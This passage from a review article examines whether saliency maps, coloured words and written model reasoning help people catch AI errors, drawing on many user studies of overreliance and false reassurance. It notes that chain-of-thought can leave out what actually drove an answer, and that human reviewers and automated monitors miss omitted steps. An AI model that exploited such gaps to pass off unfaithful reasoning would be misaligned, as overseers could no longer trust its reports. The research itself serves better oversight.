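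Part of the reason may be that people who saw explanations of the classifier tended to accept more of its labels, whether right or wrong. A company that tests a heat map only on ordinary traffic, where most labels are right, could therefore mistake more acceptance for better judgement. Familiarity with the technology did not seem to help. When 11 machine-learning researchers did the task, the five with Grad-CAM maps scored 68 percent and the six with similar images scored 77 percent, though the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

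If people used the content of a saliency map, a bad map should make them rely less on the AI's estimate. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people who guessed ages from photographs of faces. Everyone who saw an AI estimate got it from the same model, but the maps differed. Some were that model's real maps, and others came from a second model trained on pictures whose background brightness indicated the person's age. A third set was random, with highlights near the edge of the picture, away from the face.

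People's age guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without the AI and 8.4 years with its estimate. When they also saw a saliency map, the error was 8.0 years with a genuine map, 8.5 with a map from the second model, and 8.7 with a random one. None of these differed significantly from the error with the estimate alone. The faulty maps also did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the estimates, although the data are consistent with an effect of up to a year and a half. Participants rated the genuine maps 5.4 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, and still gave the random ones 4.7. One participant wrote that the AI had done poorly at recognising the face "but the ages sound mostly correct".

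Medical training may make people more discerning. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI's suggestion, which was right 70 percent of the time. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a short written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points more accurate with maps than with written explanations. They still ranked the maps last of the four displays and thought the AI was less accurate with maps than with written explanations, although its accuracy was the same.

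In this experiment, saliency maps were safer than text explanations but not clearly better than no explanation. Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

### What separates gains from losses

Müller found 47 studies that compared people with and without saliency maps. About 55 percent reported a benefit, 70 percent reported no effect and 30 percent reported harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study can report different results in different conditions. The percentages don't measure the size of the effects, but Müller could look for what the successful studies had in common.

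The usefulness of saliency maps depended most on the task, and they helped most consistently when people were looking for a fault in the model itself. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing the maps, although the study had no comparison group. In controlled experiments that Müller reviewed, people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, but they did not reject it completely. Interviews with professional developers also support using maps to find faults, but developers who had found one apparent fault in a few maps sometimes stopped looking for others.

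Saliency maps rarely helped people classify images of everyday objects or similar bird species. With few exceptions, they also did not help experts classify medical scans or sonar images of mines. Maps did help people learn to tell similar categories apart. In those studies, people received maps as feedback during training and did better on a later test.

In tasks about the model, maps helped mostly when the model was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image, they helped only when the model was right. Checking labels is a task about the image, so maps tend to help overseers when the model is right, even though overseers need help when it is wrong.

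How much a map helps also depends on the cause of the error. Maps can expose a model that relies on the wrong region, such as snow, but they help little when two categories share the same features. In one study Müller describes, maps did not help people work out which of two similar fox species a classifier would choose. Shen and Huang's missing shower curtain fits this pattern less well, because that error came from the background. But their participants had to name the model's wrong label, which takes more than noticing that the model relied on the room.

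How useful maps appear also depends on what they are compared with. People with maps usually did better than random guessing, but not in every condition. Compared with a confidence score, adding a map helped only sometimes. Of the 25 studies that compared plain maps with more elaborate maps or other explanations, 76 percent found the plain maps worse, though many of these studies aimed to promote a new method. Adding information about what the model had detected, such as images with similar content in the highlighted area, helped in every study that tried it.

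The evidence Müller collected in her search, which ended in February 2024, is uneven. Only 53 percent of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and only 9 percent used experts in the subject of the images.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) is also limited by its small sample. It gave 42 people with machine-learning experience two tasks from a developer's work. In one, people chose which of two models would classify an image correctly. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. No map significantly improved their accuracy, not even an artificial "oracle" map that the researchers had designed to point to the answer. On the first task, people who always had the oracle map scored 76 percent and those with no map scored 68 percent. But each of the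 seven groups had only about six people, so a real gain of that size could easily have gone undetected.

Their participants' comments are more informative. One of the two models had learned to detect cars instead of buses and trains, and 42 percent of the people with oracle maps described this, compared with 17 percent of those without maps. On the blurring task, real maps seemed to hinder people. Five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring left the model's negative answers unchanged, but only one in eight with real maps did. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every image focused on reading the maps and missed simple patterns across images.

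Saliency maps are more likely to help when the hard part of a job is finding something. Müller cites older research on visual inspection, including luggage screening and mammograms, in which correct highlights consistently improved people's performance, while wrong ones made people miss real targets and report targets that were not there. In a quality control experiment by Müller and colleagues, people performed worse with misplaced simulated highlights than with no highlights. A study of physicians in her review found a similar pattern with real saliency maps, which improved diagnosis when a disease was present but led to false diagnoses of healthy patients.

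It remains unclear how much a saliency map would add in such work. Müller had to exclude several studies of this kind because they introduced the AI's advice and the map together.

### Why a map on the right object reassures people

When a saliency map highlights a sensible part of the image, people tend to infer that the label is correct. This inference is weak, because a classifier can use the right object and still misidentify it. For example, a classifier that confuses two dog breeds will base both its right and wrong answers on the dog. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heat maps often marked the main object whether or not the label was correct.

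The more often saliency maps for wrong labels highlight the right object, the less such a map should reassure the viewer. Suppose the map highlights the right object for 95 of every 100 correct labels and 90 of every 100 wrong ones. Seeing the right object highlighted should then raise the odds that the label is correct by only about 6 percent (95 divided by 90 is about 1.06).

For some networks, the arithmetic of Grad-CAM helps explain this overlap. In the X-ray network that Chapagai and colleagues used, the values in all the map's cells, before negative ones are set to zero, add up exactly to the label's score minus a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image. A confident error has a high score, so its map also has a lot of red, and in a chest X-ray most of it falls on the chest.

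Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a saliency map's concentration on the chest could separate a model's correct findings from its wrong ones, using 303,768 decisions by each of two models at three sites. They measured concentration relative to an even spread over the image. For the convolutional network, the typical concentration was about 1.6 times an even spread for both correct and wrong findings. They measured how well concentration separated the two by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The area was 0.48 at the hospital that supplied the training data, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better at all three sites, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

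In Hanoi, 57 percent of this network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50 percent. No radiologists took part, so the study measured the information in the maps, not how doctors would use it. It also tested only how concentrated the maps were on the chest, and finer details might reveal more. But Grad-CAM looks less promising on the newer of the two models, a vision transformer. The brightest point of its maps fell inside the area radiologists had outlined only 38 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the convolutional network and 89 percent for other radiologists.

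A saliency map can mislead people. In Kayser's experiment, three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was. When the AI's advice was wrong but the map was relatively good, or the advice was right but the map was poor, people with maps were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than people with no explanation. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports an earlier experiment with images that researchers had altered to fool a classifier. For some of these images, people mostly rejected the wrong label when they saw the whole image but accepted it when they saw the explanation.

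Some recent user studies still compare maps with people's expectations. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the part of a painting that showed a given item, such as a convex mirror, and then ranked seven maps by how well they matched that part. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) compares maps from 16 methods with what people expect a detector of fake images to rely on. Such comparisons can identify the map that people find most sensible, but that map may also make a wrong label most convincing.

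### How to test for false reassurance

A designer can do a first test of saliency maps without recruiting anyone, using a set of outputs already known to be right or wrong, preferably from the place where people will use the tool. The designer scores each map by how much of it falls on the relevant object, then checks whether this score separates right outputs from wrong ones better than the model's confidence does. If it does not, reviewers who judge maps by their location will gain nothing from them. Local cases matter because the relationship between map location and correctness can change from one site to another. When Chapagai and colleagues combined map location with confidence using data from the training hospital, the combination detected the convolutional network's errors in Hanoi less well than confidence alone.

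A second map, for the label the model ranked next, is also worth making. With a network like theirs, this takes almost no extra computation because a single run yields the maps for all the labels. If the maps for "pneumonia" and "fluid in the lungs" look the same, neither map can help a reviewer choose between the two labels.

The test with people can follow Kayser's design. Experts rate whether each map marks a sensible region, ideally without knowing whether the label is right. The designer then chooses cases that cover all four combinations of right or wrong label and sensible or poor map. One group of reviewers sees the labels without maps, a second sees them with the real maps, and a third sees them with sham maps like Nguyen's, which mark the main object regardless of the classifier. If the second group catches fewer of the wrong labels that have sensible maps than the first group does,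 the maps are falsely reassuring reviewers. If the sham maps have the same effect, a highlight on the object is probably enough to reassure them.

The results should be weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of wrong labels without maps. With maps, they catch 75 percent of wrong labels when the map is poor but only 48 percent when it is sensible. In a test with equal numbers of both, the catch rate rises to 61.5 percent, so the maps seem to help slightly. But if 80 percent of the model's real errors come with sensible maps, the catch rate in use will be about 53 percent, and the reviewers would do better without the maps.

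## Coloured words in text and code

Displays can colour words as well as images, and red can mean two unrelated things. Attribution colouring marks the input words that most influenced the model's output, much as a saliency map does for parts of a picture. Uncertainty colouring marks output words to which the model assigned a low probability.

A reviewer who confuses attribution colours with uncertainty colours will check the wrong thing. Suppose the person who reviews the mental-health chatbot's transcripts sees the word "tonight" in dark red. If the colour shows attribution, the automated monitor scored the conversation as dangerous largely because the patient wrote "tonight", and the reviewer should ask whether that was a sensible reason. If it shows uncertainty, the chatbot wrote "tonight" when other words were nearly as likely, perhaps while telling the patient when a crisis line opens,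 and the reviewer should look up the opening hours.

### From probabilities to colours

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far, and the software picks one. Programs usually store the natural logarithm of the chosen token's probability, which is 0 for a certain token and more and more negative for less likely ones. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned this number into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1:

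u = 1 − exp(log-probability)

The function exp undoes the logarithm, so u is simply 1 minus the token's probability. The difficulty is that people read words, while models often split a word into several tokens. Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of a word's tokens before applying the formula. Here is what that does to a drug name made of three tokens:

| | Log-probability | Uncertainty u |
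|---|---|---|
| First token | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| Second token | −0.2 | 0.18 |
| Third token | −2.1 | 0.88 |
| Average of the three | −0.8 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the three | −2.4 | 0.91 |

The last token had a probability of only about 12 percent, so the model could easily have written a different ending, which may name a different drug. Averaging across the tokens first hides this low probability. If the display colours only words that score above 0.6, it leaves the drug name uncoloured.

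Adding the log-probabilities instead gives the probability of the whole word, here 9 percent, but it penalises long words. If the score is one minus this probability, a word of three tokens at 90 percent each scores 0.27, while a single-token word at 90 percent scores 0.10. Colouring each word by its least likely token still shows where the model was unsure and penalises length less.

None of these scores measures whether a word is true. A token's probability depends on how well it fits the preceding text, given the patterns the model learned in training. If many web pages repeat a wrong date, that date fits well. Once a model has invented a court case, the words that usually follow a case name also become likely, so most of the invention can stay uncoloured.

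Asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers differ does not solve this. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring phrases, reports that the answers differ least for confident falsehoods, where the model repeats the same wrong claim every time.

Low probability doesn't prove an error either. If four names for a variable in a program are equally good, none can have a probability above 25 percent, so the one the model picks will score at least 0.75. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) expected programmers to mistake this uncertainty for a sign of a bug, and they tested an alternative.

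### Colouring code by likely edits

As an alternative, they coloured the tokens that a programmer would probably have to change. They had Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, write solutions to three short Python exercises, and every solution contained errors. Nine programmers corrected the solutions, six for each exercise, and the researchers coloured every token that at least four of the six had changed or removed. For comparison, they made a version that coloured tokens with a probability below 0.694, a threshold they chose so that both versions had about the same number of coloured characters (203 for likely edits and 205 for low probability).

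Thirty other programmers, all from one large technology company, then had up to ten minutes for each of the three exercises. Each programmer did one exercise without highlights and one with each kind of highlight. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program, measured accuracy.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
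| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster when highlights marked likely edits than when they marked low-probability code, but their advantage over programmers without highlights was only borderline significant. The time limit probably shrank these differences, because it cut off 70 percent of attempts in the two slower conditions and 44 percent in the fastest. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

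Colouring by probability failed mainly because it marked the wrong things. It highlighted the beginnings of loops, comparison signs and words such as "class" and "return", most of them correct, but not a keyword that does not exist in Python. One participant remembered a highlight every two or three lines and said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". The programmers' edits support this explanation. They left 74 percent of the low-probability tokens unchanged with highlights and 77 percent of the same tokens unchanged without them. When the highlights instead marked tokens likely to be edited, programmers left 35 percent of those tokens unchanged, compared with 54 percent without highlights.

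Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that this was a best case, because they built the highlights from corrections to the same code they were testing. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code from its users' past corrections. Those corrections include changes of taste and leave out errors that nobody noticed. The missing errors are a serious gap for oversight, because people least need a display for the errors they already notice.

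### Words, reasoning steps or whole answers

Uncertainty can also apply to a step in an argument or to an entire answer. Villavicencio and colleagues compared these levels with 192 people in the United States who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from a written answer by GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group of 48 saw only the answer. Another saw words in shades of red, with a slider to set the threshold. A third saw a diagram of the central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty. The last group saw a single bar for the whole answer. Everyone could open the answer's links or search the web.

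| | No uncertainty shown | Coloured words | Diagram of arguments | Single bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

No display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Coloured words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw them accepted 89 percent of its right answers and 57 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 83 and 52 percent in the group shown no uncertainty information. If rejecting an answer counts as a flag, these averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 with coloured words and 0.9 without, and a threshold (c) of about 0.7 with them and 0.5 without. The colours made people more reluctant to reject answers and hardly improved their ability to tell wrong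 ones from right ones. A likely reason is that most words stay pale even in a wrong answer.

As with heat maps, coloured words would look like an improvement in a test on mostly correct outputs. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, coloured words would raise their accuracy from about 79 to 84 percent, but people would also accept more of the wrong answers.

The diagram had a different drawback. People who saw it opened links on about 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34. The size of the drop in link use is doubtful because one of the paper's confidence intervals for clicks extends above 100 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, but outside evidence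 was of limited use to lay people on these questions. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. The drop in searching could do more harm on questions that a quick search would settle.

The single bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers without clearly changing how often they agreed or checked. Participants mostly liked the bar and the diagram. Some found the coloured words a useful guide to what needed checking, but others called them "visual noise".

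The experiment compared three realistic products that differed in the source of their uncertainty estimates as well as in their level of detail, so it did not fully isolate the effect of detail. The colours came from token probabilities, whereas the bar and the diagram used estimates that the model generated of its own uncertainty. Better estimates might have improved the results for all three.

Colour does seem to work when it marks a real error that the reader can check. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes a car-shopping experiment in which a chatbot gave an implausibly small cargo space for a large SUV because it had used the measurement with the seats up. People seldom asked a follow-up question when the figure was uncoloured, but they did so more often when its colour marked it as uncertain. However, they rated the search lower when it used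 colours. The average rating was 4.2 without colours, 3.9 when only uncertain figures were coloured and 3.7 when confident figures were coloured too.

### How people read attribution colours

The simplest way to measure a word's influence is to delete it and see how much the model's output changes. If a model gives "The service was not good" a 90 percent chance of being a negative review, and only 20 percent without "not", then "not" gets a score of 0.7. A widely used method called integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real text and adds up how much each word changes the output along the way. The display then shades each word according to its score.

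*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the shades correctly. The researchers showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. They had assigned the shades at random, so a word's length or meaning gave no clue to its score.

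Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. People also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. They gave the same shade a lower rating in a long sentence or beside darker words. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, apparently because people partly judged what would have mattered to them. Ratings also rose gradually over the session.

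A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. A third, with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients, confirmed the effects of word length and relative shade. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that neighbouring words also affect how people interpret the colouring.

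One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because there seemed to be no reason for it to matter. This would be a worrying mistake for an auditor, because basing decisions on punctuation is the kind of model fault that attribution could expose, and the participant saw the evidence but dismissed it as implausible.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Bar charts, which give every word the same drawing space, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to counteract predicted misreadings removed the drift over time but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Most of the other distortions remained with either remedy.

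### Highlights that people like

Even a reader who interprets every shade correctly may not catch more errors. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people each judge eight answers to questions about short passages. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw passages highlighted by integrated gradients or another attribution method. Others saw highlights made by people asked to mark the words that supported an answer. Control groups saw only the answer's location highlighted, or no highlights. Further groups received written explanations or none.

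| Highlights in the passage | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| Other attribution method | 73% |
| Made by people | 72% |
| Answer's location only | 72% |

These differences were not significant, but with only 15 or 16 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Participants did rate human-made highlights as significantly more helpful than those from either attribution method. The gap was 1.2 points out of five for integrated gradients, the display whose users scored highest. People shown integrated gradients also took longer, and Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful highlights made them read the passage more carefully.

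Human-made highlights don't show how a model arrived at its answer. They overlapped with the machine-made highlights by less than a quarter on the researchers' measure. People probably liked the human-made highlights because they would have marked the same words themselves.

Across all the groups, including those with written explanations, participants caught 283 of 544 wrong answers (52 percent) and rejected 29 of 544 right ones. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (correlation −0.38). This result is partly due to the study's design, because anyone who trusts an AI that is wrong half the time will do badly.

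Highlights can also link an answer to the facts it uses. *HoT* (2025) had 63 students check solutions to arithmetic and reading problems in which the model had highlighted the facts it took from the question. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25 percent. Students with highlights recognised 84 percent of the correct solutions but only 55 percent of the wrong ones, and the paper concludes that highlights tend to make people believe an answer is right. A model can copy the facts correctly and still make a mistake when it calculates with them.

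### Patterns across many outputs

Colouring words in a single text is little help to an auditor who wants to know how a new model differs from the old one, because the auditor has to compare hundreds of texts. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, built a tool that collects outputs from two models or prompts and lists the words, or sets of words, that appear much more often in one group than in the other. When they compared stories about a "Dr. Li" by Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the list included the word "she". They then found that the doctor was a woman in 220 of 500 stories by Llama 2 and in 393 of 500 by Llama 3.1. In another comparison, the doctor ate oatmeal for breakfast in 305 of 500 stories by GPT-4o-mini and in none by GPT-3.5.

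The researchers tested whether the lists help people by showing 47 participants two groups of ten texts, each about 30 words long. Without a list, fewer than 60 percent noticed that the doctors' gender differed between the groups, and only 25 percent noticed a difference in the crops that farmers harvested. In the crop task, 54 percent reported differences that were just random variation. More people found the real difference when they saw the list of distinguishing words, especially in the crop task.

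This use of highlighted words is more promising because the reader can confirm a pattern by looking for it in the texts. But the displayed words always pointed to the real difference, so the experiment does not show what people do when the list misses something. In a separate test with planted differences, the method Hedderich and colleagues chose for their tool found larger shifts but missed one from 50 to 60 percent male doctors. It also missed many of the rarer word changes. An auditor who takes an empty list as proof that nothing changed could overlook a small bias or a rare failure.

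### How much to colour, and the errors that stay plain

Every threshold leaves some errors uncoloured. Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains ten wrong ones, and a designer tries two settings:

| | Generous colouring | Sparse colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Words coloured | 200 | 30 |
| Errors among them | 8 | 5 |
| Coloured words per error | 25 | 6 |
| Errors left plain | 2 | 5 |

With generous colouring, the reviewer has to check 25 words for each error and may soon give up, like the programmer who ignored the highlights. Sparse colouring is worth following, but it leaves half the errors in plain text, so whether it helps depends on how carefully the reviewer still reads that text. A reviewer who catches six of the ten errors without colours, and 90 percent of the coloured errors with them, must also catch at least 30 percent of the uncoloured errors to do as well as before.

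Several programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues took the absence of highlights as a sign that code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". *SpanUQ* warns of the same inference and advises designers to avoid anything that suggests the unmarked text has been checked.

The behavioural data give no sign that highlighting likely edits made programmers neglect the rest of the code. Programmers with highlights left 87 percent of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged, while those without highlights left 79 percent of all tokens unchanged. This difference is weak evidence of neglect because the unhighlighted tokens needed fewer changes. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, programmers without highlights also left about 87 percent of those same tokens unchanged. The calculation counts edits, however, and not missed errors.

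Missing content is harder to highlight because there is no word to colour. In one exercise, the only highlighted error was a surplus "0". Deleting it made the program pass the unit tests, but the program still failed in a special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with this highlight submitted such a program, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. The highlight did not clearly make the mistake more common, but programmers who made it with this highlight finished sooner, in 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where something may be missing.

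In interviews, the programmers asked for few highlights. Many liked darker and lighter shades that would show them where to look first, but almost all rejected exact probabilities. They also disliked a single score for the whole program because it would not help them find the bug. Some preferred colours on whole lines or blocks, and others wanted a slider for the highlighting threshold. A slider lets people reduce clutter, but doing so also leaves more errors uncoloured, and the slider doesn't show how many. The designer can test each setting on outputs with known errors and display beside the slider the share of those errors left uncoloured.

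A test of the display should place known errors in both coloured and uncoloured text, and include some omissions. If the colours help reviewers catch eight more of the errors in coloured text but cause them to miss ten more of the others, the reviewers are better off without the colours.

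## Written reasoning and arguments from the model

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer, a technique called chain-of-thought, and products often show users these steps or a summary. Models may also give reasons with the answer or argue for one course of action. An overseer reads this text hoping to find the step where the model went wrong. But the text leads towards the model's answer, so the overseer may accept that answer and miss a mistake.

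The written steps are also not a reliable record of what produced the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a chain of thought can leave out factors that determined the model's answer. This matters a lot to an auditor who wants to know why the model behaves as it does. It matters less to someone who only has to accept or reject the answer, since a sound argument is a good reason to accept it whatever happened inside the model.

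### Do explanations only make people agree?

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues published *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an experiment that many researchers later designed studies to respond to. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or solved reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as they were gave its answer and confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, which could be highlighted words for the reviews and was a written argument for the law school questions.

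Bansal and colleagues found that people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but that explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also tried an adaptive version that explained the AI's two most likely answers when it was unsure, so that people would see a case for each, but this did no better than showing the confidence score.

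In another paper from 2023, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos, who led the study of highlighted code, and her colleagues argued that people check an answer only when they think the gain is worth the effort. If so, explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because they hadn't made checking any easier. The paper rejected another reading of such results, that people are naturally inclined to defer and any explanation makes them defer more.

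In five studies, 731 people had to pick the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In some conditions the AI only named an exit, and in others it also drew a path to it, which visibly ran through a wall when the exit was wrong. The path reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, because people could find the way themselves. Explanations that took more effort to check did not have this benefit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when they earned a bonus for correct ones.

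*In Search of Verifiability*, a 2024 essay by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, turns the point into a general theory. It reinterprets earlier experiments and reports no new ones. Fok and Weld argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that being clear or fully describing the model's reasoning doesn't make it useful by itself. They were pessimistic about how often explanations allow verification, because most decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, can't be checked the way a path drawn through a maze can.

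Their theory fits the results of Bansal's experiment fairly well. Someone judging a beer review has to read it anyway, and a few highlighted words don't show that the model's verdict is right. Checking a written argument for answer C on a law school question takes about as much work as answering the question.

### What a check costs

A simple version of the cost argument fits in one line. Checking is worth a reviewer's time when

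p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is what the reviewer loses by accepting a wrong answer, and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose an AI names the wrong exit from a maze one time in five, and the player loses the equivalent of ten minutes' work by choosing a wrong exit. A check that always finds the error then saves two minutes on average, before subtracting the time spent checking. The player therefore accepts the AI's answer when checking means tracing a hard maze by hand, which takes four minutes, but checks when there is a drawn path to follow, because seeing whether it crosses a wall takes only fifteen seconds.

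A quotation with a page number can do the same for text. Say a model reports that a 60-page insurance policy covers burst pipes. Finding the clause by reading the policy might take half an hour, while comparing the quotation with the cited page takes one minute. The comparison can reveal that the model invented or altered the quotation, or that the quoted words don't support the claim. It does not reveal an exclusion for unheated buildings on page 41 that the model never mentioned. For that error q is close to zero, and the only good check still takes half an hour. A reviewer who has just confirmed the quotation may be less inclined than before to do that longer check.

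Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people for their 2025 paper, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, as Bansal's team had found. People relied less on wrong answers when the answer came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The inequality implies that people have less reason to check a model as it becomes more accurate. If the AI in the maze improves until it is wrong one time in a hundred, a check saves the player only six seconds on average, so the fifteen-second look at the path is no longer worthwhile. L also counts only the reviewer's own loss. A reviewer whose pay depends on the number of transcripts closed may lose nothing when a dangerous reply gets through, and making the check easier will not change that.

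Two earlier results are harder to reconcile with the argument that people skip checks when the effort outweighs the benefit. Skitka's students could check their aid by looking at a gauge, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. When Johnson tripled the bonus for a correct diagnosis, people accepted more of the AI's errors, whereas the bonus in the maze study led them to accept fewer. The argument may still fit both results, because looking at a gauge takes attention away from the joystick, and extra effort may not help in a task with no decisive check. But it explains nothing if we decide that a check took too much effort only after seeing that people skipped it. Vasconcelos and her colleagues saw the need for an independent measure, so in their last study they had people choose between tasks at different rates of pay to measure how much they valued each kind of explanation.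 Designers can use a cruder measure by timing how long a careful person takes to confirm an answer with and without the explanation.

### Errors that readers of reasoning miss

If the argument about checking effort is right, some errors in written reasoning should be much easier to catch than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured the difference with 800 online workers. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The worker then answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

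The researchers took reasoning they had verified as sound and inserted one of three types of error into some of it. Omissions left out a premise or step that the conclusion needed, contradictions made one step conflict with another, and hallucinations added a detail that was not in the picture or the description.

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
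|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| With a hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If the first row is the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for hallucinations but only 0.7 for omissions. Readers can find a contradiction in the text and check a hallucination against the picture. To notice an omission, they have to work out what a complete argument would contain, which is most of the work of making the judgement without the model.

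Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined ordinary reasoning from six models. A test that plants equal numbers of the three error types could therefore overstate how many errors people catch in real use. People caught about 58 percent with that equal mix, but they would catch about 51 percent if six in ten errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly. Some of the missed omissions may be harmless, though, because a reader can correctly assume an unstated step.

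People who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it (a correlation of −0.29), and the correlation was stronger for trust in the system (−0.45). Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreement makes people stop looking for errors. The workers answered the question about errors first, and finding an error is a good reason to agree less. People who overlooked a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 on average and their trust in the system at 3.12, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning. Those who caught the error gave average ratings of 3.30 and 1.99.

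The researchers also varied the tone, adding words such as "definitely" and "obvious" to some versions and "might" or "perhaps" to others. Workers reported errors in 50 percent of the hedged versions, 47 percent of the neutral ones and 41 percent of the confident ones. Tone barely affected agreement or trust. The percentages cover both flawed and sound reasoning, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. A confident tone could make people more reluctant to flag anything. But the drop was largest for omissions, which people already missed too often.

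This test was hard in that moral questions have no agreed answer to check against. But it was easy in that the form asked everyone whether there was an error, while a developer skimming an agent's reasoning between other tasks isn't asked to look for one.

Automated monitors also missed omissions more often than contradictions. Six models given the same question as the workers caught 70 to 94 percent of contradictions and 30 to 68 percent of omissions. Replacing a generic prompt with one that described the possible types of error raised the detection rate for omissions from 31 to 79 percent, at the same false-alarm rate of 20 percent. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90 percent, but half of the sound reasoning then triggered an alarm. Human reviewers might also do better with a form with the question "What is missing?" than one with "Is this right?", though Park and colleagues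 did not test this.

### Plain steps and elaborate formats

A designer can lay out the same reasoning in many ways, and a more organised layout should make it easier to check. Lim and colleagues compared six formats with 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual problems in each format, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in all six. For the error test, they put a wrong calculation or a false premise into some solutions. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, with some solutions sound and others faulty, and had to identify the faulty step or say there was none.

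| Format | False alarms on sound solutions | Faulty step found | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no worked steps | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
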